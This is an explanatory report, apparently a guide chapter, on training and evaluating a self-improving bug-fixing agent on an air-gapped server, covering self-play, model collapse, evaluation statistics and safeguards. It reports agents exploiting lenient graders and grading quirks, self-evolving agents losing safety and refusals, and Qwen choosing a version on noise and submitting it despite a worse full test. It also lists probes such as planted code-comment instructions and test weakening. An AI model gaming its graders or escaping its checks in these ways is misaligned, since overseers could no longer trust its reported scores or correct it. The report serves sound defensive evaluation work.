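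The process began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose the most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training puzzle was about code. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

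The loop needs only the model and Python, so it could run unchanged behind an air gap. The company shouldn't expect gains this large from Qwen3.8-27B, because Zhao and colleagues mostly started from base models with little training in reasoning, and a 2026 model has presumably had a lot. They also found that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, which is a good reason for someone to read the transcripts.

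A natural form of self-play for the bug-fixing agent is to break working code and then repair it. The existing test suite can confirm that the change caused a failure and that the repair removed it.

R-Zero, also from 2025, does without a verifier. One copy of a model writes questions and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer becomes the official one. If a share *p̂* of the answers agree with it, the question earns

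1 − 2 |*p̂* − ½|,

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, so the first copy learns to write questions that the second finds difficult.

Majority voting can pick a wrong answer, especially if the question is hard. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's official answers fell from 79% to 63% during training. R-Zero still beat Absolute Zero in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so majority voting can work for a few rounds. It could suit a company that has mathematics questions but no answers. It is a poor fit for fixing bugs, because two correct patches may look quite different and the company has tests it can use instead.

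The quality of the generated tasks may matter more than how the system rewards the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles about the output of Python programs. A filter admitted a puzzle only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. Accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter, even when the reward for an answer depended only on how many other attempts agreed with it. When the filter was removed, accuracy fell below 1%, even when Python checked the answers, because the model had started to write programs whose output depended on chance. Those puzzles often had no right answer to learn.

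When the filter let through 20% of the invalid puzzles, it did little damage, and accuracy on new puzzles was 65.1%. At 40%, accuracy was 0.4%, but the failure did not show in an average that included other kinds of tasks, which was still slightly above its starting level. On the server, the corresponding filter would run every new bug's tests at least twice on both the broken and the working code, and reject any bug whose results change between runs on the same code.

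Pu and colleagues ran these experiments on one machine with eight accelerators, each with half the memory of those in the example server. Even in the best runs, the model learned quickly for 160 training steps, more slowly until about step 440, and then stopped improving. By the end, fewer than 1% of its new puzzles were both valid and suitably difficult. Loosening the filter did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

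### Keeping the tasks useful

A training task can be valid and difficult but still useless, as Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) show for mathematics in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They used 3,323 statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never proved 1,346 of them. The researchers therefore had a second copy of the model write an easier, related statement for each unproved one, and rewarded that copy for statements the first could prove only some of the time.

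Over a long run, the second copy learned to write statements that were hard only because they were convoluted. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original problems. The first copy could prove many of these statements, but doing so did not help it solve the original problems.

The remedy was a third copy of the model, the guide, which scored each new statement for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved problem. With the guide, the model was on course to eventually prove 67.1% of the original problems, versus 65.5% without it. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could with four tries at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had practiced on these exact problems for more than six billion tokens. But a company often wants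 to solve a fixed set of problems and may not care how well the model does on others.

The self-play used only copies of one small model and the Lean checker. The preparation was done online with OpenAI's models, which removed statements that were impossible to prove and wrote 2,048 examples to teach the guide its output format. An operator could do both jobs before disconnecting the server. Bailey and colleagues also had to keep the model's attempts varied. One popular training method made them nearly identical, so all eight attempts at a statement tended to succeed or fail together. When that happens, the model has nothing to learn from, as the GRPO formula shows.

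Another way to choose tasks is to measure their effect on training. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a task if learning from it would change the weights in the same direction as learning from a set of reference problems. This method beat Absolute Zero on coding and mathematics. But when the model that wrote the tasks was also shown the reference problems as examples, it could earn rewards by copying them. Giving extra weight to novelty stopped this. On the server, the reference problems could be recent bugs that matter to the company, as long as they aren't in the held-out test set.

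In theory, this kind of learning need not run out soon. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network, linking related ones. If the network is well connected, a system that moves from theorem to theorem in random steps can exponentially increase the number it has proved. The result depends on assumptions about how well a trained model can prove theorems close to those it knows. A company's repositories are also much smaller than the endless supply of theorems in mathematics.

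### Learning from stored documents

The system can turn the manuals and articles on the server's disks into training material, even though most of them can't be checked automatically the way code and proofs can.

SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT, trains a model to write its own study notes. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of its implications. The system trains an adapter on these notes, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Notes that lead to better answers earn a reward, so the model gradually learns to write the kind that help it most. On a set of encyclopedia passages, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 47.0% after training on notes it wrote following two rounds of this process.

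SEAL needs questions with known answers, which the operators would have to write or load. It also needs a small training run for each candidate set of notes. Trying five sets for each of 1,000 manual pages takes 5,000 runs. Even at a minute each, these would occupy one accelerator for three and a half days. If the agent only needs to look up facts, a search tool uses less compute and is easier to update. Training makes more sense for knowledge that affects nearly every task, such as the conventions of an in-house programming language.

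In SPICE, another method from 2025, one copy of the model reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text. A second copy has to answer without seeing the document. The developers reported average gains of 8.9 points in mathematics and 9.8 in general reasoning. Because the answer comes from the document, SPICE doesn't rely on majority votes as R-Zero does. It needs a large collection of text, but the server's prose, code and manuals should be more than enough. Its main weakness is that the model will learn any error in a document as if it were true.

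A few examples from people can also keep self-play from drifting. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses R-Zero's two copies but shows the question-writing copy a handful of human-written problems. The other copy then trains on human and generated questions of medium difficulty. The company could similarly supply a few dozen bugs that its programmers consider typical, and the operators could replace some every month.

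### Plateaus and model collapse

Most closed training loops stop improving after a few rounds. In *FormulaSPIN* (2026), a model that learned to write spreadsheet formulas went from 63.4% to 69.1% in four rounds and then stayed there. *π-Play* (2026) found only marginal gains, or none, after the second round of training on search tasks. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds and then barely changed or declined. There are exceptions, such as a system in *MM-Zero* (2026) that learned to reason about images and was still improving after five rounds.

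Training past the plateau can make the model worse. Wang and colleagues ran six methods for 15 rounds each, and with every method performance rose, leveled off and then declined. R-Zero's accuracy on new mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The model's solutions had become more alike. Eight attempts at a problem included 2.6 different correct solutions on average at the peak and 1.4 at the end. This loss of variety is hard to notice from the training data. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that generated questions can differ in wording while repeatedly exercising the same few skills.

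Wang and colleagues propose a warning signal that doesn't require any test questions. After each round, the system trains a very small model on that round's data and measures how badly it predicts the next round's data:

C = average prediction error on the new data − average prediction error on the old data.

If C is close to zero, the new round contains little that the previous one didn't. Stopping once C had stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds raised the average final score of the six methods from 39.0 to 46.3, within a point of the best score possible with any stopping time. In one test, measuring C added about 2% to the computation. A model can still learn from outside data when C is low. In another experiment, adding selected outside examples after the stopping point raised the score by a further 2.1 points.

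Model collapse is the gradual decline of models that train on their own output. Its basic cause is sampling. If one in 1,000 of a model's texts uses a certain rare construction, and the model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. The successor may then never produce it. Each generation can lose more rare features in this way, and nothing restores them.

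In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own text for ten generations, in English, German and Turkish. Without filtering, the way the language built meanings from parts became more regular at first, then less regular. Keeping only texts that served a task sustained the early gain, but discarding texts at random did not. A verifier should therefore protect a bug-fixing model better than training on less data would. But the verifier checks only whether a patch works, so it won't stop the agent from writing every patch in the same style.

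Original data offers more protection. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of training successive models. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error in a simple statistical model grows in proportion to the number of generations *n*. If the new data joins the old, the error never exceeds

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its original value. The reason is that the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the collection and so adds only 1/*n*² to the squared error. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in the first case and about 1.5 times in the second. Experiments with language models showed the same contrast, though the exact limit applies only to the simple model.

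Dodgson and colleagues used a simulator to compare policies for keeping data. Their agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote scripts to free up storage in a network of simulated Linux machines. Each new generation trained on successful attempts, plus 500 older examples from a public collection to preserve general skills. They trained each new adapter on the original model rather than on top of the previous adapter, which keeps errors from accumulating in the weights.

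| Data used for each new generation | Storage freed by the first version | Best later version | Thirteenth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 3.1% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| The three most recent generations | 3.4% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| The three best-scoring generations | 4.3% | 11.6% | 5.7% |

The line trained on the best-scoring data lost most of its gains in the last two generations. With only one line per policy, this could be bad luck. Dodgson and colleagues suspect that the policy mixed strategies that worked in different situations but didn't work well together. General programming ability also fell slightly in all three lines. The company can easily keep every transcript, since even 100,000 take up only a few gigabytes.

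The experiment also shows why the choice of goal matters. The researchers deliberately designed the task so that the agent had to work out how to get into neighboring machines to free more storage. A company that isolates its server because the agent might break into other computers should not train the agent in a simulator that rewards break-ins.

### RSIGym's data runs with and without a network

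Few experiments compare training with and without a network. The closest is one that Meng and colleagues ran in RSIGym, the research environment from the previous section. They asked Claude Opus 5 to improve a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model by changing only its training data, keeping the harness and training settings fixed. They ran this on Terminal-Bench once with a public network and once without. Before this training, the Qwen model succeeded in 28 of 267 attempts, a score of 0.1049.

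In the run without a public network, Opus 5 wrote its own tasks, collected about 2,600 trajectories (records of attempts) and trained nine versions of the model. Early versions did badly, and increasing the training set from 45 to 1,691 examples did not help. Opus 5 eventually traced the problem to the data format. The examples had merged the model's private reasoning into its visible replies, so the trained versions had learned not to reason first. A later version, trained on 690 of the original model's own trajectories in the correct format, did much better in development tests. Opus 5 submitted that version, which succeeded in 21 of 267 attempts, a success rate of 0.0787. The run took eleven and a half hours and cost $469.

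This result shows little about the effect of the network. The connected run also failed to improve the model, with 23 successes, and a difference of two attempts between single runs is not meaningful. The offline run was also not air-gapped, because it still had the hosted Opus 5 as researcher and teacher, package mirrors for software, and a remote training service.

Both runs suggest that a capable researcher can spend hours producing data and still make a model worse. When Meng and colleagues let agents change the harness and the training together, the more heavily trained version scored lower in eight of ten comparisons. But training sometimes helped substantially. A DeepSeek model detected malformed tool requests from an early version of the target, then trained the target on 227 trajectories. In the same harness, the target's score on a set of real software bugs rose from 0.344 to 0.600.

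The model in that case apparently had a specific, correctable fault. The company should look for similar faults in its own agent's transcripts before generating thousands of examples. It should also first train a small adapter on a few dozen examples, since a formatting error would show up within an hour. The test must be large enough to tell a real gain from luck. In Qwen3.8-27B's failed attempt to improve itself, training on 472 examples raised its score from 0.58 to 0.75 on six tasks, but the gain vanished on the full set of 37.

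### What a closed server can teach its model

Code and mathematics suit closed training best because a computer can check the answers and the system can make new tasks by breaking programs or varying theorems. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play research and found it concentrated in fields like these, where checking is easy. Within code, results will be best where tests are thorough. A parser with 5,000 test cases is much better for training than a web page that someone has to look at.

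Control problems are also suitable if the simulator is good. A system could learn to schedule a factory's machines or steer a simulated vehicle without outside data. But the simulator's errors persist, like a verifier's blind spots. If a simulated floor has slightly too much grip, training will favor movements that rely on the extra grip, and further practice inside won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to bring in measurements from the real machine to find it.

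Matters of taste are harder to check because the only available judge may be another model. Yu and colleagues tested nine judge models on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Most did no better than chance without written criteria, but accuracy rose to between 64% and 84% when criteria were provided. The best result came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that would fit on the example server. This accuracy may be enough to make the agent's explanations clearer, particularly if reviewers check a sample. But training a model against such a judge for months would probably teach it to exploit the judge's remaining errors.

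Training on data made inside can't teach the model about current events, such as a library's release of a new version last week or the discovery of a flaw that affects the company's code. It may even make the model more confident in outdated answers, because the server's stored documents and old tests all agree with them.

Untested scientific questions pose a similar problem. A model can derive the consequences of a known theory and check the calculations, but it can't find out whether a new compound is toxic by generating more text about it. Someone has to test the compound in a laboratory and bring the result to the isolated machine.

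## Testing a change and deciding whether to keep it

The bug-fixing server can produce new versions of itself much faster than its operators can find out whether those versions are better. If the machine were connected, outside users and public benchmarks would eventually reveal a bad version. Because the machine is air-gapped, the company has little evidence beyond its own tests and needs to know how reliable they are.

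### Five steps before adopting a change

Suppose that the system proposes a harness edit or a new adapter. A careful operator could put it through these steps:

1. The improvement loop runs the candidate and the current version on the same development bugs. It can read every transcript and repeat the tests as often as it likes, so a good score only qualifies the candidate for the next step.
2. A second, cheaper computer in the room runs both versions on the held-out test set. The loop has no account on that computer and learns only whether the candidate passed.
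3. The second computer checks both versions' behavior, for example whether they leave files outside the repository alone and report honestly that a repair failed.
4. A programmer reads the edit, the results and a sample of the transcripts, then approves or rejects the candidate. Under the SL5 draft, this is also when someone would sign new code that runs beside protected weights.
5. The operators save the complete current version, confirm that they can restore it, and only then install the new one.

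A cable can join the two computers without breaking the air gap. The agent has to read a held-out bug report to attempt the repair, so the second computer must also keep the resulting transcripts away from the loop. Otherwise the bugs will soon turn up in the agent's memory or training data.

The earlier plan for the server's disks includes 1,000 old bugs. The company could hold out the 300 most recent, which probably resemble its future work best, and use the other 700 for development and training.

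### How much luck a score contains

If a version repairs a share *p* of *n* bugs, the standard error of its score, a measure of how far luck typically moves it, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error of a 30% score on 100 bugs is 4.6 percentage points. A version that would repair 30% of all such bugs could easily score 25% or 35% on a particular hundred.

Comparing two versions on separate sets of bugs is harder because luck affects both scores. With about 1,900 bugs per version, a 3-point gap equals two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. But a version that really is 3 points better will miss that threshold about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs to reach a chosen power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a 3-point difference with 80% power,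 the company would need about 3,750 bugs per version, far more than it has.

Running both versions on the same bugs helps a great deal, because bugs that both repair or both miss cancel out. If the versions disagree on a share *d* of the bugs and the real gain is Δ, the number of bugs needed for 80% power is about

7.85 × (*d* − Δ²) / Δ².

| Share of bugs on which the versions disagree | Bugs needed to detect a 3-point gain |
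|---|---|
| 43%, as with unrelated results | 3,750 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 5% | 430 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they require no extra resources. They also make small tests easier to interpret. In the earlier example, a harness edit raised the number of repaired bugs from 41 to 49 out of 100. If the new version repaired eight bugs that the old one missed and lost none, a version no better than the old one would do that well by luck only 0.4% of the time. If it gained 12 and lost 4, the figure is 4%, and if it gained 20 and lost 12, it is 11%. The new total is 49 in all three cases, so the operators need the result for every bug to distinguish them.

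Pairing can't remove the randomness in the agent's own behavior. The same version may fix a bug in one run and miss it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine complete benchmark runs per agent, and that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Three runs, a common choice, are often too few. When *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on open-weight models by their three-run averages, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws of runs.

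Repeated attempts can partly make up for a shortage of bugs. If two versions disagree on 10% of the bugs purely through luck, four attempts at each of 215 bugs provide about as much information as one attempt at each of 860. With one attempt at each of its 300 held-out bugs, the company could reliably detect a gain of about 5 points. Four attempts per bug would lower that to about 2.6 points, but testing both versions would then occupy the server's processors for three days.

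These figures are optimistic because bugs from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 300 bugs come from ten repositories, 30 from each, and results within a repository have a correlation of 0.05. The set then provides only about as much information as 120 unrelated bugs. Ignoring this correlation is one way to underestimate the uncertainty. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation programs report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The operators don't need to write the statistical code themselves. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates sample sizes, adjusts for related questions and corrects for multiple comparisons, and they could load it before isolating the server.

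### The best of many candidates

An improvement loop usually tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, which is probably also one of the luckiest. Suppose it tests 50 candidates on 100 bugs, and each would repair 30% in the long run. The highest score will on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear to repair about 40%. The error is somewhat smaller if all the candidates attempt the same bugs, because they then share some of their luck.

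Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect by letting small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions and solving mathematics problems. They scored the results on 600 questions the loops never used. Loops that used only 16 questions to choose between versions overstated their accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points.

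They also tested GEPA, a program that improves prompts. Qwen3.8-27B, the base model the company is considering, wrote the instructions for a smaller model. GEPA started from an instruction it had already improved and used 16 questions to choose among new ones. It reported further gains of 25 points on each of two sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Loops that rewrite agents have the same problem. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied seven methods for improving an agent's prompts, skills, memory or harness while its weights stay fixed. In 16 runs of two of these methods on Terminal-Bench, the loops' own scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested every version with eight attempts per task, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

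Some of the proposals were good. In a pool of 100 written skills, choosing the best one for each task would have raised the success rate by about 3.3 points more than luck could explain. But a single test run identified the better of two skills only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. This part of the study used just 11 tasks. Zeng and colleagues also note that programs with exact, repeatable scores, such as the fast kernels described earlier, may not have this problem.

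Large gains are easier to detect, but they can come from exploiting flaws in the grading. Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest improvements on twelve benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the original prompt typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually adapted the agent to a quirk in the grading. After the researchers corrected the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

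A stricter rule for accepting changes did not help Hu and Tang's loops. When they required a statistically significant gain on 16 questions, the loops rejected so many useful rewrites that final accuracy on one task was 7 to 12 points lower than when the loops kept any rewrite that scored better. The first rewrite of a crude instruction often brought a large, real gain, but most later rewrites did harm.

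The company could therefore use a loose rule inside the loop and a strict one for the version whose patches its programmers see. The loose rule would let the loop explore, and every week or two the operators would use the held-out bugs to compare the loop's latest version with the one in use. Both versions need new runs, because the old version's original score may have been lucky too. Hu and Tang found that keeping even 64 questions out of selection removed the average overstatement of a loop's gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large for judging gains of a few points.

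Adding new bugs keeps the held-out set useful. Every decision based on the set reveals a little about it, so after dozens of decisions the version that has been kept may suit those 300 bugs rather than bugs in general. The company's programmers find new bugs all the time, so staff can carry some in every month and remove the oldest.

The operators can also measure the behavior an edit is supposed to change. The example edit is meant to make the agent run tests after changing a file, and detecting a change in how often it does so takes far fewer attempts than detecting a small rise in repairs. In Zeng and colleagues' preliminary analysis, one such measure was 13 to 57 times less noisy than pass-or-fail results. Such measures can confirm that an edit changes the behavior as intended, but an agent that runs more tests does not necessarily repair more bugs.

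### Qwen3.8-27B's attempt to improve itself

In one RSIGym run, Meng and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B improve itself. The setup resembled the company's plan, except that training and testing ran on remote services. The tasks were office, finance and science problems from the SkillsBench benchmark.

On six of the tasks, training on 472 examples seemed to raise the score from 0.58 to 0.75. Training on 856 examples gave 0.58, and the 472-example version with less reasoning scored 0.33. Qwen chose the version that scored 0.75 and cancelled a fuller test of the 856-example one. In the official evaluation on all 37 tasks, with three attempts at each, the original model scored 0.5666 and the chosen version scored 0.5626.

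The statistics above explain the disappointing result. On six tasks, one extra success raises the score by 0.17, which is the entire apparent gain, and the standard error is about 0.20. Qwen had also picked the best of several results. It tested the chosen version on the full set and got 0.51, but submitted that version anyway.

The official evaluation also has limits. Qwen had access to the tasks during development, which should if anything have favored the trained version, and 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain or loss of several points. The run still shows that a model can carry out every step of an improvement loop competently yet base its main decision on noise.

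### When repeated changes still permit a guarantee

More careful testing reduces the risk of a bad decision, but the company might want a guarantee that a system that keeps changing itself can still learn from limited data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when such a guarantee exists.

The argument starts from a standard result about learning from examples. A learner chooses a rule from some family, such as all straight lines that divide points on a page into two groups. The family's capacity, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points for which it can produce every possible grouping, which is three for straight lines. If the capacity is finite, some fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to come close to the best rule in the family with high probability, whatever the source of the examples. If the capacity is infinite,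 no fixed number of examples is enough for every source.

A self-improving system can change the family of rules it chooses from. It might start with straight lines, then switch to curves, then to ever more complicated curves, and each switch looks like an improvement because the new family fits its data better. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if and only if the set of all rules the system could reach has finite capacity. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because an endless series of simple families can combine into one with infinite capacity.

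They propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new version must stay within a family of capacity *K*, chosen in advance, and its error rate on *n* validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth having, and ε allows for luck. Apart from a constant factor,

ε = √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*),

where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the real error rate by at least τ. This also limits how many changes the system can accept. If the error rate starts at 70%, the best reachable rate is 40% and τ is 1 point, there can be at most 30.

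The proof assumes that all examples are independent and come from one source that never changes. The validation examples must be separate from the training data, and each version must be the one in its family that best fits the training data. Someone must choose the family, the capacity limit and the thresholds before looking at the validation results. Under these conditions, the system can use the same validation set for any number of decisions. If the validation results influence any of those choices, the system needs new examples or a special method for reusing the old ones.

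The bug-fixing server meets few of these conditions, because its bugs are related and the company's code changes over time. It would also need an impractical number of examples. Even with a capacity of only 100, reducing ε to 1 point would take about a million, and a model with 27 billion parameters has a far larger capacity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large models often do much better on new data than such worst-case formulas predict, so the system may still work without meeting the conditions.

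The result is more useful as advice on design. The company can limit the width of adapters, the size of the agent's memory and the parts of the harness that the loop may edit, and can write down its acceptance rule before the first test. The guarantee also requires that the system cannot weaken that rule. If the system may edit the rule, something else has to check those edits, a problem Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved. For one server, the simplest answer is to let only people change the rule.

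### Keeping the grader out of reach

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can propose changes to its own prompts, tools, memory and improvement procedure. A fixed program, the kernel, holds the graders, the private tests, the budget and the record of past versions, and the agent can't edit any of it. The system relied on hosted Claude models, so it was not air-gapped, but the agents usually worked in containers without network access.

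The kernel runs each solution in a separate sandbox and does not rely on the agent's account of what it did. Scores range from 0 to 1. The kernel accepts a change to the agent only if neither the development score nor the held-out score falls by more than 0.03 and the new version's cost is at most 1.5 times the old version's. If a change raises the score by more than 0.3, the kernel holds it for a person to review, because such a jump may come from a faulty test. The operator can return to any earlier version.

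The system tested only one change that it had devised for itself, a set of four lessons from earlier work. The development score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the change. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. Its original version produced all the discoveries in the main campaigns.

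The private tests did not prevent every false gain. Agents took advantage of lenient scoring four times, usually within a single round, and Ganesan admits that two of the verifiers were exploitable for a full round before he fixed them. Of the 39 runs that beat their starting version, 8 owed some or all of the gain to a scorer he later corrected. In two of the four incidents, the agents had described what they were doing in their notes, so reading the notes is an easy way to catch such problems.

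In another run, an agent wrote a verifier whose score ranked results in the wrong order, and none of the automatic checks detected the error. The checks confirmed that the verifier accepted valid answers and rejected invalid ones, but not that better answers scored higher. The company can test for this by checking that every new grader scores a known good patch above a known bad one.

If the test allows a drop of 0.03, ten changes in a row could each lower the score by 0.02 and still pass, for a total drop of 0.2. The operators should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the current one.

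### Judge models and their errors

The server can use a judge model to score qualities that tests can't measure, such as how clearly the agent explains its patches. The operators should keep the judge's weights, instructions and settings the same for as long as they want to compare scores. If the judge changes along with the agent, a higher score may only mean that the judge now gives higher scores to the same work.

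A frozen judge still makes mistakes. Suppose that it approves 90% of good explanations and 20% of bad ones. If a share *p* of the explanations is good, the share it approves is

0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*).

When *p* rises from 50% to 60%, approvals rise from 55% to 62%, so a 10-point gain looks like 7. The operators can correct for this if they know the two error rates. The problem is worse when a change makes bad explanations more persuasive. If the judge now approves 30% of them, approvals rise from 55% to 60% even though the explanations are no better. Mistakes that always favor the same fault do the most harm, as with verifier errors in training data.

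People therefore need to label a fresh sample whenever the agent's style changes noticeably. If two programmers independently grade 200 explanations from the old and new versions, the company can estimate the judge's error rates on each version.

Model judges are a poor substitute for tests of whether a change helps. Zeng and colleagues had models read full transcripts and pick the better of two skills, and the models were right 45% to 49% of the time. A more capable model might do better.

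### Changes in behavior

A new version can fix more bugs than the old one and still behave less safely. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of self-improving systems for this problem in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. The models trained with the self-play method Absolute Zero all became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the models every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

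Changes outside the weights can have the same effect. A coding agent based on a large Qwen model wrote down strategies from its earlier work on software bugs. With these notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's behavior was stable for about 50 rounds and then suddenly got much worse. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

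The remedies Shao and colleagues tried only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Restoring an earlier version is more dependable than these remedies.

Later research suggests that ordinary work alone can cause such changes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. It traced much of the decline to experience that emphasizes carrying out tasks, which is nearly all the experience a bug-fixing agent has.

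*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could edit their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical copies that could not. The self-editing assistants completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies, but failed 43.9% of the safety tests. The copies passed all the safety tests, partly because the researchers had searched for cases where only the self-editing assistant failed. Across all the tests tried during that search, the self-editing assistants failed 32% and the copies failed 24%.

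A monitor that read the assistants' written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor was less effective when the fault was in a tool the assistant had written, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused harm. Operators should therefore test new tools directly as well as read transcripts.

Paired tests also work for behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method in which both versions answer the same questions and the acceptable difference is set in advance. The method also compares a model with itself to measure how much the answers vary by chance, and includes a model with a known change to confirm that the test can detect one.

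For the bug-fixing agent, the questions should resemble its work:

- Does it obey an instruction that someone has planted in a code comment?
- Does it weaken or delete a test to make a patch pass?
- Does it use a password that it finds in a configuration file?
- Does it refuse to add a hidden way into a program?

An agent that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests without a failure, so a perfect result doesn't rule out rare misbehavior. For the most serious kinds of misbehavior, the company needs several hundred tests, including some where breaking a rule would raise the agent's score.

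### Logs and returning to an earlier version

If a fault appears weeks after a change, the operators need to know when it began and what it affected. An event log records every action, model response, test result and change in order. If the log is append-only, new entries can be added but old ones can't be altered. The second computer is a good place for the log, because an agent that controlled the server could rewrite the record of its own actions if the log were stored there.

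*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a program that goes further and reconstructs an agent's entire working state from such a log. It replays a run from the recorded model responses instead of calling the model again, so the replay is exact even though a model may answer the same question differently each time. It can also branch from any point in the log, so the operators could go back to just before a harness edit, apply a different edit and compare what follows without repeating the earlier work.

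Nakajima presents this as a suitable foundation for self-improving agents but did not test it with one. The logs also grow, and ActiveGraph has to replay a very long one in full. A replay can't undo effects on other systems. If the agent's patch is already running on the company's website, returning to last month's agent won't remove it.

Going back to an earlier version means restoring everything that shaped the agent's behavior, including the weights or adapter, harness, memory, tools and settings. If the operators restore the old harness but leave the new memory, the fault may return. They also need to roll back the training data, because a faulty version may have produced hundreds of transcripts that later versions learned from. Each transcript should be labeled with the version that wrote it, so that the operators can remove all of the faulty version's transcripts and retrain. They should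 practice a full restoration every few months, as with any backup.

### What the server can't test

Some questions have no answer inside the room, however good the tests are:

- The agent can't try live web tasks, such as finding the documentation for a new library. A saved copy of a website can test whether it reads pages well, but not how it copes with pages that change.
- The operators can't check whether its knowledge is current, because the tests are as old as the stored documents.
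- They can't compare the agent with models released since the server closed. Its score could rise every month while it falls further behind what the company could download.

The *Infinity Machine* experiments include an example of the second problem. One agent chose a mathematical record to beat, and another rejected the task because the record was out of date. The second agent could learn this only because it had internet access. Without that access, the system might have reported a discovery that someone else had already surpassed.

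Visiting evaluators can fill part of the gap by bringing tasks that neither the operators nor the system has seen, running them on the second computer, and taking them away or destroying them afterward. Their main advantage over the company's own staff is that they did not write the original tests, and they may notice assumptions that the staff share. The system may change again the day after a visit, so the evaluators should record exactly which version they tested, and the company should invite them back after any major change.

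If the server's exported report gives scores on a public benchmark, along with the number of attempts and the time limit, staff outside can run the newest models under the same conditions and compare. They can't do this with the held-out bugs unless those bugs are allowed to leave the room. The report's reliability depends on the honesty and competence of whoever produced it. An outsider can check the arithmetic but can't tell from the scores whether a verifier was faulty.

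### Warning signs and stopping rules

The company should decide in advance what would make it pause or stop the loop, because after weeks of work it will be tempted to explain away bad results. The thresholds below are examples for the bug-fixing server.

| Warning sign | What may be happening | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The development score rises for three rounds but the held-out score does not | The loop is adapting to the development bugs | Replace the bugs and return to the last version that passed |
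| One change raises the score by more than 15 points | A faulty verifier, or the repair of an obvious fault | Hold the change until a programmer has read 20 of the new successes |
| Reviewers reject more patches that passed the tests | The agent is satisfying the tests without fixing the bugs | Pause training and improve the tests |
| The agent uses twice as much time per repair | The gain may come only from extra attempts | Compare the versions again with equal time |
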